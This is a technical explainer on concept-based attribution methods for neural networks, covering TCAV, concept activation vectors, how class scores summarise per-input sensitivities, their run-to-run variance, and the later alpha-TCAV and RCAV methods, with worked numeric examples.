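# Concept-based attribution for neural networks: global and local importance, and nonlinear concepts

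## How a network's output is related to a human concept

Concept-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output in terms of properties that people can name. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from written rules, so its code doesn't show why one photograph gets the label "zebra" and another the label "horse". A concept-based method starts from a property such as "striped", locates it among the network's internal numbers, and measures how strongly the output depends on it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, introduced the first widely used method of this kind, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Most later methods keep some of TCAV's steps and replace others.

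### Layers, logits and gradients

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The list passes through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the sum is −2.0, the function is the S-shaped sigmoid, and the neuron passes 0.12 to the next layer. Many networks use a simpler function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The nonlinearity is necessary because layers that only multiplied and added would be equivalent to a single layer.

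A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. In a layer with m neurons, they form a vector of m numbers, which is a point in an m-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. With two neurons, this space is a plane. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the geometry works the same way.

The network finally outputs one number per class, called a logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for zebra, horse and cow become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

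The gradient of a quantity that depends on many numbers, such as the zebra logit, is a list of slopes, one for each number. Each slope is the rate at which the logit would change if that number alone rose by a tiny amount. Engineers use gradients during training to decide how to adjust the weights. Attribution methods use them to study what a trained network's output depends on, without changing the weights.

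### Attribution to pixels and to concepts

The older approach attributes the output to pixels. It takes the gradient of a logit with respect to every pixel, or some refinement of that gradient, and displays the result over the image as a heat map, usually called a saliency map. Each map applies to only one image. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that averaging the maps of many images does not reveal which pixels matter for a class in general, because a zebra, for example, stands in a different place in each photograph. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful map shows only where the important pixels are, not what about them mattered. A bright patch on the zebra's flank could be due to the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the outline of the body.

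Kim and colleagues tested how much people can learn from saliency maps. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and used each classifier's accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether it relied more on the image or on the caption. Fifty people then studied saliency maps and rated how important each was to the classifier. Their ratings were right about which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. TCAV scores for the same networks closely followed the accuracy-based estimate. The comparison is a little uneven, since the fifty people never had to interpret a TCAV score, but it does show that saliency maps are a poor way to find out how much a network relies on a named property.

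Concept attribution measures how a network's output is related to a human concept. It gives one number for the concept, either for a single input or for a whole class, instead of a number for each pixel.

### The steps of TCAV

The analyst first splits the trained network at some layer. The encoder, f, runs up to that layer and turns an input x into activations f(x). The head, h, runs from there to the output and turns activations into the logit of the class under study. The logit for x is therefore h(f(x)). The network does not need retraining.

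Next, the analyst collects positive examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and negative examples, usually random photographs. The concept does not have to appear in the network's training labels. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The encoder turns each example into a point in activation space, which gives one cloud of points for the positive examples and another for the negative ones.

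A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary between the clouds, defined by a vector v and an offset b such that v·a + b is positive for the activations a of concept examples and negative for the others. (The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.) The boundary is a line with two neurons, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary, so it is called the boundary's normal vector, and it points to the side where the concept examples lie. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is v scaled to length one.

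A concept's direction can be computed in more than one way. The original code fits a support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). This classifier places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Other methods, such as *ConEx* (2026), instead subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. The two methods can give different directions for the same pictures, and drawing a new set of random negative examples can also change the direction. The choice of layer matters as well. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could identify colours with high accuracy throughout a network, while their accuracy for objects and other more abstract concepts rose in the later layers.

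With the CAV in hand, the analyst can ask what happens to the logit when an input's activations move a very small distance ε in the concept direction. The answer is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x))·v

Here ∇h(f(x)) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations, evaluated at f(x). The input's concept sensitivity, S(x), is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for this picture, and negative if it would lower it.

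The last step is a count. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which S(x) > 0:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 as neutral and scores near 0 as mostly negative. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector and a score, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test that compares repeated fits.

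A relative CAV uses examples of a rival concept as negatives instead of random examples. Brown hair might be compared with black hair, for instance, or stripes with a mixture of dots and mesh. The vector then points from one concept to the other. This sharpens comparisons between concepts whose ordinary CAVs lie close together, but the score measures only relative relevance. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends relative CAVs for finding which of several concepts is most relevant, not for finding whether a concept is relevant at all. Stripes can score high against dots even if neither matters much.

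### A worked example

In this example, the chosen layer has two neurons. Two striped examples have activations (5, 4) and (8, 7), and two unstriped ones have (1, 1) and (0, 1). The boundary with the widest margin is the line 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3.9, so the CAV is v = (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the average unstriped activation from the average striped one gives the same direction here. Suppose the head computes the zebra logit as h(a) = 3a₁ − a₂²/2, whose gradient is (3, −a₂). The results for three zebra photographs are as follows.

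| Picture | Activations | Concept reading, v·a (boundary at 3.9) | Zebra logit | Gradient | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 3.8 | 11.5 | (3, −1) | 1.8 |
| B | (5, 3) | 5.8 | 10.5 | (3, −3) | 0.6 |
| C | (6, 5) | 7.8 | 5.5 | (3, −5) | −0.6 |

For picture A the sum is 3 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.6 = 1.8. Two of the three sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3.

The sensitivities are local, since each describes one picture, and the score is a global summary of the class. The score of 2/3 is misleading as an explanation of why the network labelled picture C as it did, because for C more "striped" means less "zebra". The score also counts sensitivities of 1.8 and 0.6 equally, which loses information that later methods try to recover.

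The example used the logit, as Kim and colleagues did. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the same derivative for the class probability. The two derivatives can differ even in sign, so a concept score is hard to interpret without knowing which output it refers to. They can differ because softmax makes each class's probability depend on every class's logit. If p is the zebra probability, its slope in the concept direction is p times the difference between the zebra logit's sensitivity and the average sensitivity of all the class logits, weighted by the class probabilities. Suppose the network gives picture B a probability of 0.6 for zebra and 0.4 for horse, and a nudge in the concept direction raises the zebra logit at a rate of 0.6 and the horse logit at a rate of 2.0. The weighted average is 1.16, which exceeds 0.6, so the zebra probability falls while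 the zebra logit rises.

### Early results

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that red was important for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other scores suggested biases in the data, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". The most important concept for dumbbells was "arms". This matched an earlier observation that a picture generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron contained an arm holding the weight.

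Another test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, one kind of aneurysm had a relatively high score, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones, and the doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell it to give that kind of aneurysm less weight.

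Many of these results match what people would have guessed, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. A method that only detected stripes in zebra photographs, without measuring how the network classifies them, would link stripes to zebras just as strongly. The retinopathy result is stronger evidence because the score matched an error the model made.

### Presence and influence

A concept is present if the input contains it, encoded if it can be recovered from a layer's activations, and influential if the network's output depends on it. A layer can encode a concept that the head does not use. In Schnoor and colleagues' procedure, the accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether a layer encodes the concept, and the sensitivities are meant to show whether the prediction uses it.

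The worked example shows that a concept's presence in a picture is different from its influence on the output. Picture A is just on the unstriped side of the boundary but has the highest sensitivity of the three. Picture C has the strongest reading for stripes, but its sensitivity is negative. Sensitivity measures how a small change would affect the logit, not how much of the current logit is due to stripes already present.

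Trained networks can also encode concepts that are irrelevant to their task. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where the bars were red or green and colour had no bearing on the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, yet its layers encoded colour well enough for the team to build significant CAVs for it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, followed a concept from layer to layer. They trained one skin-cancer classifier on ordinary images and another on data in which 40% of the melanoma images carried an artificial microscope lens, then ran both on images that included the lens. The early layers of both networks encoded the lens. It faded out in the last few layers of the network trained on ordinary images, but in the other network it took up a large share of the activations all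 the way to the logits.

An analyst who checked only whether an early layer represented the lens would have found the two networks alike. Rane and colleagues also argue that CAV-based scores fail to distinguish a concept's influence from correlations in the images used for the audit. In their tests, two kinds of CAV score assigned importance to the lens even in the network trained without it.

### Two linear approximations

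*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes TCAV as a linear approximation of both the earlier and the later layers of a network. For the earlier layers, this means that the relation between the activations and the concept must be linear, so that one direction v separates the inputs with the concept from those without it everywhere in the layer. The encoder itself can be arbitrarily nonlinear, since TCAV runs it in full.

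Crabbé and van der Schaar explain how a layer can encode a concept without representing it as a single direction, using a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If a two-neuron layer places the tigers around (1, 1), the zebras around (5, 5), the lions around (1, 5) and the cows around (5, 1), each species has its own corner, so a linear head can tell all four apart. But the striped animals are in opposite corners, and no straight line has tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. Subtracting the average of the unstriped animals from the average of the striped ones doesn't give a direction either, because both averages are (3, 3). The layer still separates striped from unstriped animals, but only with a nonlinear boundary. This property of the encoder is called nonlinear encoding.

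Existing evidence suggests that a single direction can represent a concept some of the time. Kim and colleagues based their method on earlier findings that simple linear classifiers can recover meaningful properties from a network's activations, and Nicolson and colleagues report that concept classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy. The remaining errors might come from nonlinear encoding, badly chosen examples, or a layer that encodes the concept only weakly, and accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause.

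The other approximation concerns the head. TCAV uses a derivative, which describes an infinitesimal step, to represent the effect of the concept. Picture B has a sensitivity of 0.6, so the linear forecast for a step of length 2 along v is a gain of 1.2 in the zebra logit, but the actual gain is 0.48. For a step of length 5, the forecast is a gain of 3, but the logit drops by 1.5. A concept has a nonlinear effect when, as here, the output does not change in proportion to movement along the concept direction. This can happen even if the CAV is perfect, and a concept with a highly nonlinear encoding can still feed into a perfectly linear head.

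Only one of the two approximations can be detected from the sensitivities. TCAV computes a new gradient for each input, so if the head is nonlinear, the sensitivities differ from picture to picture, as they do for A, B and C. But it uses the same CAV for every input, so the sensitivities can't show whether tigers and zebras need different directions.

Splitting the network at the last layer before the logits makes the head linear, because each logit is then a weighted sum of the activations. But the gradient of a logit is then the same for every input, so every picture has the same sensitivity to the concept and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The concept may also still be encoded nonlinearly in this layer, as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example of the four animals.

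## Combining scores for single inputs into a score for a class

The TCAV score counts positive sensitivities and ignores their size. Kim and colleagues noted in their original paper that another metric could take size into account, but they valued the count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class. However, a concept can work very differently in two classes and still get the same score in both. The count can also be less stable than the sensitivities behind it.

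### Lost size and cancellation

Suppose a class has ten inputs, nine with a sensitivity of +0.01 to a concept and one with a sensitivity of −5. The TCAV score is 0.9 because nine of the ten sensitivities are positive, and most readers would take that for a strong positive influence. But the concept hardly matters for those nine inputs, and it works strongly against the class for the tenth. The mean sensitivity is (9 × 0.01 − 5)/10 = −0.491.

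Scores for a class can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. In a network that recognises vehicles, water might raise the vehicle score for pictures of boats and lower it for pictures of cars. If five boat pictures each have a sensitivity of +3 to water and five car pictures each have a sensitivity of −3, the TCAV score for water is 0.5 and the mean sensitivity is 0, although water affects the vehicle score for every picture.

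Researchers often take a score of 0.5 to mean that the concept has little or no influence. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5 and treats zero as no sensitivity. Pfau and colleagues subtract 0.5 from their own class score, so 0 means the concept is irrelevant. Under either convention, water would count as irrelevant to vehicles.

| Sensitivities of ten inputs | TCAV score | Mean | Mean absolute value |
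|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at +0.01, one at −5 | 0.9 | −0.491 | 0.509 |
| Five at +3, five at −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Five at +0.001, five at −0.001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 |
| All exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schnoor and colleagues point out the oddity in the last row. TCAV counts only sensitivities above zero, so a concept with no effect gets the same score as one that lowers the logit for every input.

### Choosing a summary

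The right summary depends on what the analyst wants to know. The sign count gives the share of inputs in a class for which a small step towards the concept would raise the logit. A single extreme input can't distort this share much. The sign count also doesn't depend on the units of the activations, which makes it useful for comparing layers. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Schnoor and colleagues found typical sensitivities of about 0.001 in one layer and 0.01 in a later one.

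The mean gives the average rate at which the logit would change if every input in the class moved the same small distance along the CAV. It takes size into account, but opposite effects cancel and one outlier can dominate, as the −5 does above. (Some later methods average an effect added up along a path from a baseline, instead of a derivative.)

The mean absolute value measures how strongly the logit responds to a concept, regardless of direction. It is the only summary in the table that separates the vehicle example from the row of tiny effects. However, a CAV always contains some random error, and taking absolute values makes errors in both directions positive, so even an irrelevant concept gets a score above zero. The analyst therefore needs to compare the score with those of meaningless concepts, for example with a permutation test.

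An analyst would see that the vehicles fall into two groups only by looking at the full distribution of sensitivities. Plotting a histogram takes little extra computation, since TCAV has to compute all the sensitivities anyway, and the analyst can then look at the pictures in each group. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect language models, keeps the sensitivity of each input instead of counting signs. It uses the tanh function to map the sensitivities to between −1 and 1, because it compares them with differences between probabilities.

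### When the head is linear

With a linear head there is no distribution to look at, because every input has the same sensitivity. The logit is then

h(a) = w·a + c

and its gradient is w for every input, so

S(x) = w·v

When the logit is a linear function of a layer's activations, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, so it keeps the sign of w·v but loses its size. This applies to the last layer before the logits. It also applies to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because the network only averages that layer's activations over the image, which is a linear operation, before taking the weighted sum.

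Small changes in the CAV can then change the score from 1 to 0. If w = (3, −4) and the CAV is (0.81, 0.586), the sensitivity is about +0.09 and the score is 1. A refit with other random examples might give a CAV of (0.79, 0.613), a sensitivity of about −0.08 and a score of 0. An average score of 0.7 over many refits would mean that 70% of the CAVs had a positive dot product with w, not that the concept helps 70% of the inputs.

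Even with a linear head, the derivative of the class probability varies from input to input because softmax is nonlinear. With two classes, though, its sign is the same for every input, so the count is no more informative.

### How scores vary between runs

The refits differ because each uses a new draw of random examples as negatives. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau studied how fast this variation shrinks as the number of random examples, N, grows while the concept examples stay the same. They defined the variance of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries.

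The effect of the number of random examples, N, is easiest to work out for a CAV computed as a difference of means. Only the average of the random examples changes between runs, and the variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N, so the variance of the CAV falls as 1/N. For logistic regression and the support vector machine, Wenkmann and Garreau proved under certain assumptions that the CAV approaches a fixed limit as N grows, again with a variance that falls as 1/N. The sensitivity of an input is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate, as does the variance of the mean sensitivity of a class.

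The variance of the TCAV score need not fall as the number of random examples grows. Suppose an input's sensitivity would be exactly zero if the CAV came from infinitely many random examples. With a finite number, the sensitivity is slightly positive about half the time and slightly negative the other half. More examples bring it closer to zero, but the TCAV score depends only on its sign, which is still about equally likely to be positive or negative.

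Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for inputs whose sensitivities are at or near zero. All the inputs share one CAV, so the sensitivities of borderline points can flip sign together, and a larger class doesn't average out these flips. If 20 inputs out of 100 flip together, the score jumps between two values 0.2 apart and has a variance of 0.01. If the same inputs flipped independently, the variance would be 0.0005. With a linear head, all the inputs in the class flip together.

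Wenkmann and Garreau present this explanation as an intuition, not a theorem. A permanent plateau requires sensitivities of exactly zero. If an input's sensitivity has a small but nonzero limit, the sensitivity will keep one sign once the noise is well below that limit, but this may take more examples than anyone draws in practice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√N and the limit is 0.01, the noise is still as large as the limit at N = 10,000.

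### Experiments across data types

Wenkmann and Garreau tested their theory on four kinds of data:

- photographs, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted";
- census records for predicting income, with "male" and "female";
- film reviews, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives;
- models that combine images and text.

They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the whole procedure ten times. To the results they fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain however large N became. These are the curves for one of the ResNet-50 layers:

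| Way of computing the CAV | Variance of the CAV | Variance of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.0168/N + 0.00307 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.0429/N + 0.000329 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that CAV variance falls roughly as 1/N throughout, but their fitted curves support this much better for some methods than for others. At that rate, going from 10 to 300 examples would cut the variance by a factor of about 30. On the curves, the factor is about 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code. With that default, the CAV itself remains noisy, so borderline points may not be the main reason the scores stay noisy.

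The size of the plateau also matters. For this layer, the remaining standard deviation of the TCAV score is between about 0.02 and 0.06, which is too small to change most conclusions. With logistic regression, it is about 0.15 in one layer of a film-review classifier, but with the difference of means, the fitted plateau in the same layer is practically zero. With a support vector machine, the remaining standard deviation for "male" in one layer of the income model is about 0.31, which makes a single run nearly useless.

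For a stable CAV, which is needed for example to remove a bias from a network, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores, because the variance of an average of s independent runs falls as 1/s. Kim and colleagues had already averaged over repeated runs, a procedure called Multi-TCAV. The number of examples needed depends on the network, the layer and the fitting method, so an analyst has to work it out again for each new setting. In Wenkmann and Garreau's tests, more concept examples also made the CAVs and the sensitivities more stable.

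A score that stabilizes as more examples are added may also settle on the wrong value. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) notes that scores may depend strongly on which kind of non-concept data the analyst chooses, and that this choice is rather arbitrary. Drawing more examples from the same source doesn't remove this dependence.

### α-TCAV

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the examples. In their model, the sensitivity of a given input has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where μ is the value that infinitely many examples would give. Suppose μ is 0.1σ, with σ positive, and the analyst has 1,000 random examples. One CAV computed from all of them gives this input the correct sign with probability 0.999, compared with 0.84 for a CAV from 100 examples and 0.67 for one from 20. Ten runs of 100 examples therefore give an average score of 0.84 for an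 input that should score 1, and 50 runs of 20 give 0.67. Splitting also raises the variance here, from about 0.0008 for the single CAV to 0.013 for ten runs. It lowers the variance for borderline inputs, which is the case Wenkmann and Garreau had in mind.

α-TCAV, which Schnoor and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses one CAV computed from all the examples and replaces the sign count with a smooth function. For a class with m inputs,

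α-TCAV score = (1/m) Σ s(α·S(x)), with s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function s is the sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 for very negative values to 1 for very positive ones. It equals 0.5 at zero, so a sensitivity near zero contributes about 0.5, and its contribution doesn't jump between 0 and 1. An October 2026 revision instead uses the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, which has nearly the same shape after rescaling and simplifies the calculations.

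The parameter α controls how steep the curve is. As α approaches 0, every input's score approaches 0.5 and the result carries no information. As α grows without limit, the class score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, except that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as 0.5 instead of 0. For the class with nine sensitivities of +0.01 and one of −5, the score is 0.45 at α = 1, because the nine tiny effects are almost neutral and the large negative one pulls the score below 0.5. The score rises to 0.66 at α = 100 and 0.90 at α = 1,000.

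Schnoor and colleagues derive two particular settings. With Φ as the curve, they are

α† = √N/σ and α* = √N/(σ√(s − 1))

where s is now the number of runs in the Multi-TCAV procedure the analyst wants to match. (With the sigmoid, both values are about 1.6 times larger.) At α*, the score has the same expected value as Multi-TCAV with s runs. Multi-TCAV is therefore not a special case in the way that TCAV is, since only the averages agree.

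At α†, an input's score is the probability that μ is positive, given the observed sensitivity and no prior reason to favor either sign. A sensitivity of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01 scores 0.84, whereas TCAV would record a 1. This probability concerns the sign of the effect, not its size, so if the standard error fell to 0.001, the same sensitivity would score almost exactly 1, and the class with nine tiny effects would again score 0.9.

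Using α† also requires an estimate of σ. The May version estimated σ from the spread of sensitivities across the inputs of the class, which mixes real differences between inputs with the random error of the CAV. The October revision calibrates each input separately.

α-TCAV's gain in stability depends on α. The May version gave a theoretical reduction at α* of around half of Multi-TCAV's variance or more, but it relied on an approximation. For an input with μ = 0, the exact calculation with Φ gives two thirds of Multi-TCAV's variance when s = 2 and about 64% when s is large, a reduction of about a third.

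Schnoor and colleagues also measured the variance on ResNet-50 with three texture concepts, 1,000 random images and 50 repetitions. At α = 1, the variance was only 8–13% of Multi-TCAV's, but the scores moved towards 0.5. Part of that reduction is not a real improvement, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance. At α = 3, the scores stayed close to those of Multi-TCAV and the variance fell moderately. At α*, the variance was lower than Multi-TCAV's for every concept and every number of runs. One estimate took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Multi-TCAV with 50 runs.

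In another test, the variance of α-TCAV fell as 1/N, while the variance of the sign count stayed flat. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sign count always used CAVs from 50 random examples, while α-TCAV used all N.

Before applying the curve, Schnoor and colleagues divide the sensitivities by their root mean square, so that the same α has a similar effect in every layer. They recommend values of α from 1 to 3 and suggest trying several to see which concepts' scores depend on α. But each concept has its own root mean square, so the division removes differences in the size of sensitivities between concepts. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.001 for every input and one with a sensitivity of 1 for every input both score 0.73 at α = 1. Opposite sensitivities also still cancel, because the values of the curve at z and −z add up to 1. The score for water in the vehicle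 example is therefore 0.5 at every α.

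## Measuring a concept's effect with a finite step

Every score described so far is computed from a slope. Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), which Pfau and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead takes a finite step and measures how much the output changes.

The slope and the finite step can disagree in sign, as they did for picture B in the first worked example. Suppose the output depends on the level t of a concept as h(t) = t − t². At t = 0.3 the slope is 1 − 2t = +0.4, so TCAV would count this input as positive. But a step of 1 takes the output from 0.21 to −0.39, a change of −0.6. A step of length s changes the output by 0.4s − s², which is positive for steps shorter than 0.4 and negative for longer ones. Both numbers are correct, because the slope describes the effect of a slight increase in the concept and the step of 1 measures the effect of a large one.

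### RCAV's two scores

RCAV starts from a CAV, v, as TCAV does. Its score for a single input x is

R(x) = p(f(x) + α·v/‖v‖) − p(f(x))

Here p is the probability of the class under study, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by ‖v‖ means that α alone sets the length of the step. (This α is unrelated to the one in α-TCAV.) The score for a class is

class score = (share of inputs with R(x) ≥ 0) − 0.5

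and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Pfau and colleagues also added a permutation test for this score.

Like the TCAV score, RCAV's class score counts only signs, but it counts a change of exactly zero as positive. A concept that has no effect on any input therefore gets the highest possible RCAV score, 0.5, instead of TCAV's 0.

The two-neuron network from the first worked example shows how the scores depend on α. Suppose "horse" is the only other class and its logit is always 10.

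| Picture | Slope of the zebra logit | Zebra probability | Change for α = 2 | Change for α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.82 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With α = 2, two of the three changes are positive and the class score is about +0.17. With α = 5, the change for picture B becomes negative and the class score falls to about −0.17, so an RCAV score means little without its step length.

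### Two benchmarks

To test scores for single inputs, a researcher needs to know how strongly the concept affects the network's output for each input. Pfau and colleagues altered the concept in the image itself and used the resulting change in output as the ground truth. They then checked how often a method's scores ranked two images in the same order as these changes did. Random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly.

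One benchmark, Textured Fashion MNIST, combines textures with small pictures of clothing from a standard dataset. It tests whether a method can measure how much a classifier relies on texture. The other uses CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes used for finding tumours. Pfau and colleagues biased the contrast of these images so that a network could learn to use contrast as a false clue to the diagnosis. A developer would want an attribution method to detect this kind of flaw.

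RCAV ordered 64% of the pairs correctly on the clothing benchmark, compared with 53% for TCAV. On the slides, RCAV ordered 92% correctly and TCAV 45%.

The second gap is smaller than it looks because the 45% comes from the layer where TCAV did worst. At deeper layers, TCAV ordered 68–70% of the pairs correctly, and RCAV's lead over those results is still large, at a little more than 20 percentage points. On the clothing benchmark, RCAV got more than a third of the pairs wrong even in the reported result, and it worked only at two neighbouring layers, 6a and 6b. Without altered images to check against, an auditor would have had little reason to pick those two.

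### Is the finite step responsible?

Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failures to its use of the slope, which they consider a poor approximation of a nonlinear head. Their experiments with different step lengths make this doubtful. RCAV still gave good results at α = 0.1, and the average effect grew almost in proportion to α up to α = 10. If the response is nearly proportional over that range, a step of 0.1 measures practically the same thing as the slope. Averaging can hide some curvature, since responses that curve upwards for some inputs can offset responses that curve downwards for others, but this wouldn't explain why a step of 0.1 also worked.

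The gap could also arise because TCAV, as Kim and colleagues defined it, uses the slope of the logit, whereas RCAV measures the change in probability. The two measures can rank inputs differently even when the head is linear. Suppose that in a two-class network, a concept raises one image's logit margin (the class's lead over the other class) from 4 to 5, and a second image's margin from 0 to 0.5. The effect on the first image is twice as large in logits, but its probability rises by only 0.01, because it was already 0.98, while the second image's probability rises by 0.12. If the true effects are also changes in probability, RCAV has an advantage unrelated to the length of its step.

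Researchers who study language models have run into the same problem with activation patching, a common method that replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and records the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that effects are roughly linear in logits, while probabilities exaggerate them near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. In a factual recall experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), a ratio expressing how much one word position stood out was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 in logit differences.

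An ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of a method at a time, would have to separate the step from the output measure:

| | Logit | Class probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Slope** | TCAV as originally defined | Close to RCAV with a very small α |
| **Finite step** | Missing from the comparison | RCAV |

All four versions should use the same CAVs, layers and images, and the true effects should be available in both logits and probabilities. If the finite step matters, the lower row should beat the upper row in both columns. If the output measure matters, the right column should beat the left when the true effects are in probabilities, but not when they are in logits. The good results at α = 0.1 suggest that the output measure matters more, but they aren't conclusive. Pfau and colleagues' ablation covered only false positives, so it doesn't test the ordering of pairs.

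The ablation would also need to specify which version of TCAV it uses. According to the documentation of *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, PyTorch Concepts' implementation of TCAV, the official TCAV code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss instead of the logit. This loss is −log p, and the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. The two slopes have the same sign, so they give the same TCAV score, but dividing by p can change the order of the inputs. Pfau and colleagues label TCAV's score "cosine similarity" in their ablation. Taken literally, this would be the logit's slope in the concept direction divided by the length of the gradient. It would keep the sign but discard the steepness of the output's response, which a method needs to rank inputs.

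### How wrong slopes can be

Slopes do give inaccurate predictions in other networks, even when the output measure stays the same. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the real effects of activation patching with the effects predicted from the gradient, both measured as changes in the log-probability of the correct next word. In 14 combinations of language model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest real effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. In GPT-2, one component ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by its predicted effect.

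If δ is the step, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, the change in the output is approximately

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is the forecast from the slope, and the second corrects for curvature. Zhang and Wang found that adding the second term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other, the step was so long that the correction overshot and doubled the error, but splitting the step into five shorter ones brought the error below that of the slope forecast alone. Curvature was therefore one cause of the errors. These experiments replaced the activations of single components in language models, so they make Pfau and colleagues' explanation plausible but don't confirm it for their image classifiers.

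Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the two terms, |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|), as a warning sign. A value far below 1 means that the slope is probably adequate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the predicted change. For h(t) = t − t² at t = 0.3, the ratio is 2.5 for a step of 1 and 0.25 for a step of 0.1. For the smaller step, the gain predicted from the slope is 0.04 and the actual gain is 0.03. An RCAV user could compute this ratio for each input to check whether the finite step adds anything. The curvature of the nonlinear function inside a single neuron is not a substitute, because Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between it and the curvature of the whole network after that function.

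Another option is to take several steps and fit a line. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, adapted TCAV to test whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race. They move each input to a neutral point on the concept scale, then add the concept vector at 11 strengths from −1 to 1. The sensitivity is the slope of a line fitted to the outputs. They scale the vector so that this range matches the range of concept values measured in the model on a set of validation texts.

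A fitted line can still hide a nonlinear effect. If the neutral point in the earlier example is t = 0.3, the fitted slope over steps from −1 to 1 is +0.4, the same as the derivative, because the curved part cancels between the two sides. Yet the output falls by 1.4 at −1 and by 0.6 at +1, which a plot of the individual outputs would show. Cyberey and colleagues made such a plot for simulated court cases. Conviction rates rose steadily as they moved four models' activations towards the concept "black", so a straight line is a reasonable summary there.

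### Do all inputs shift in the same direction?

A finite step can handle a nonlinear head, but RCAV still adds the same vector to every input's activations. This matches the concept's real effect only if adding the concept to an input always shifts its activations in the same direction. Pfau and colleagues checked whether it does, using the altered images from their benchmarks.

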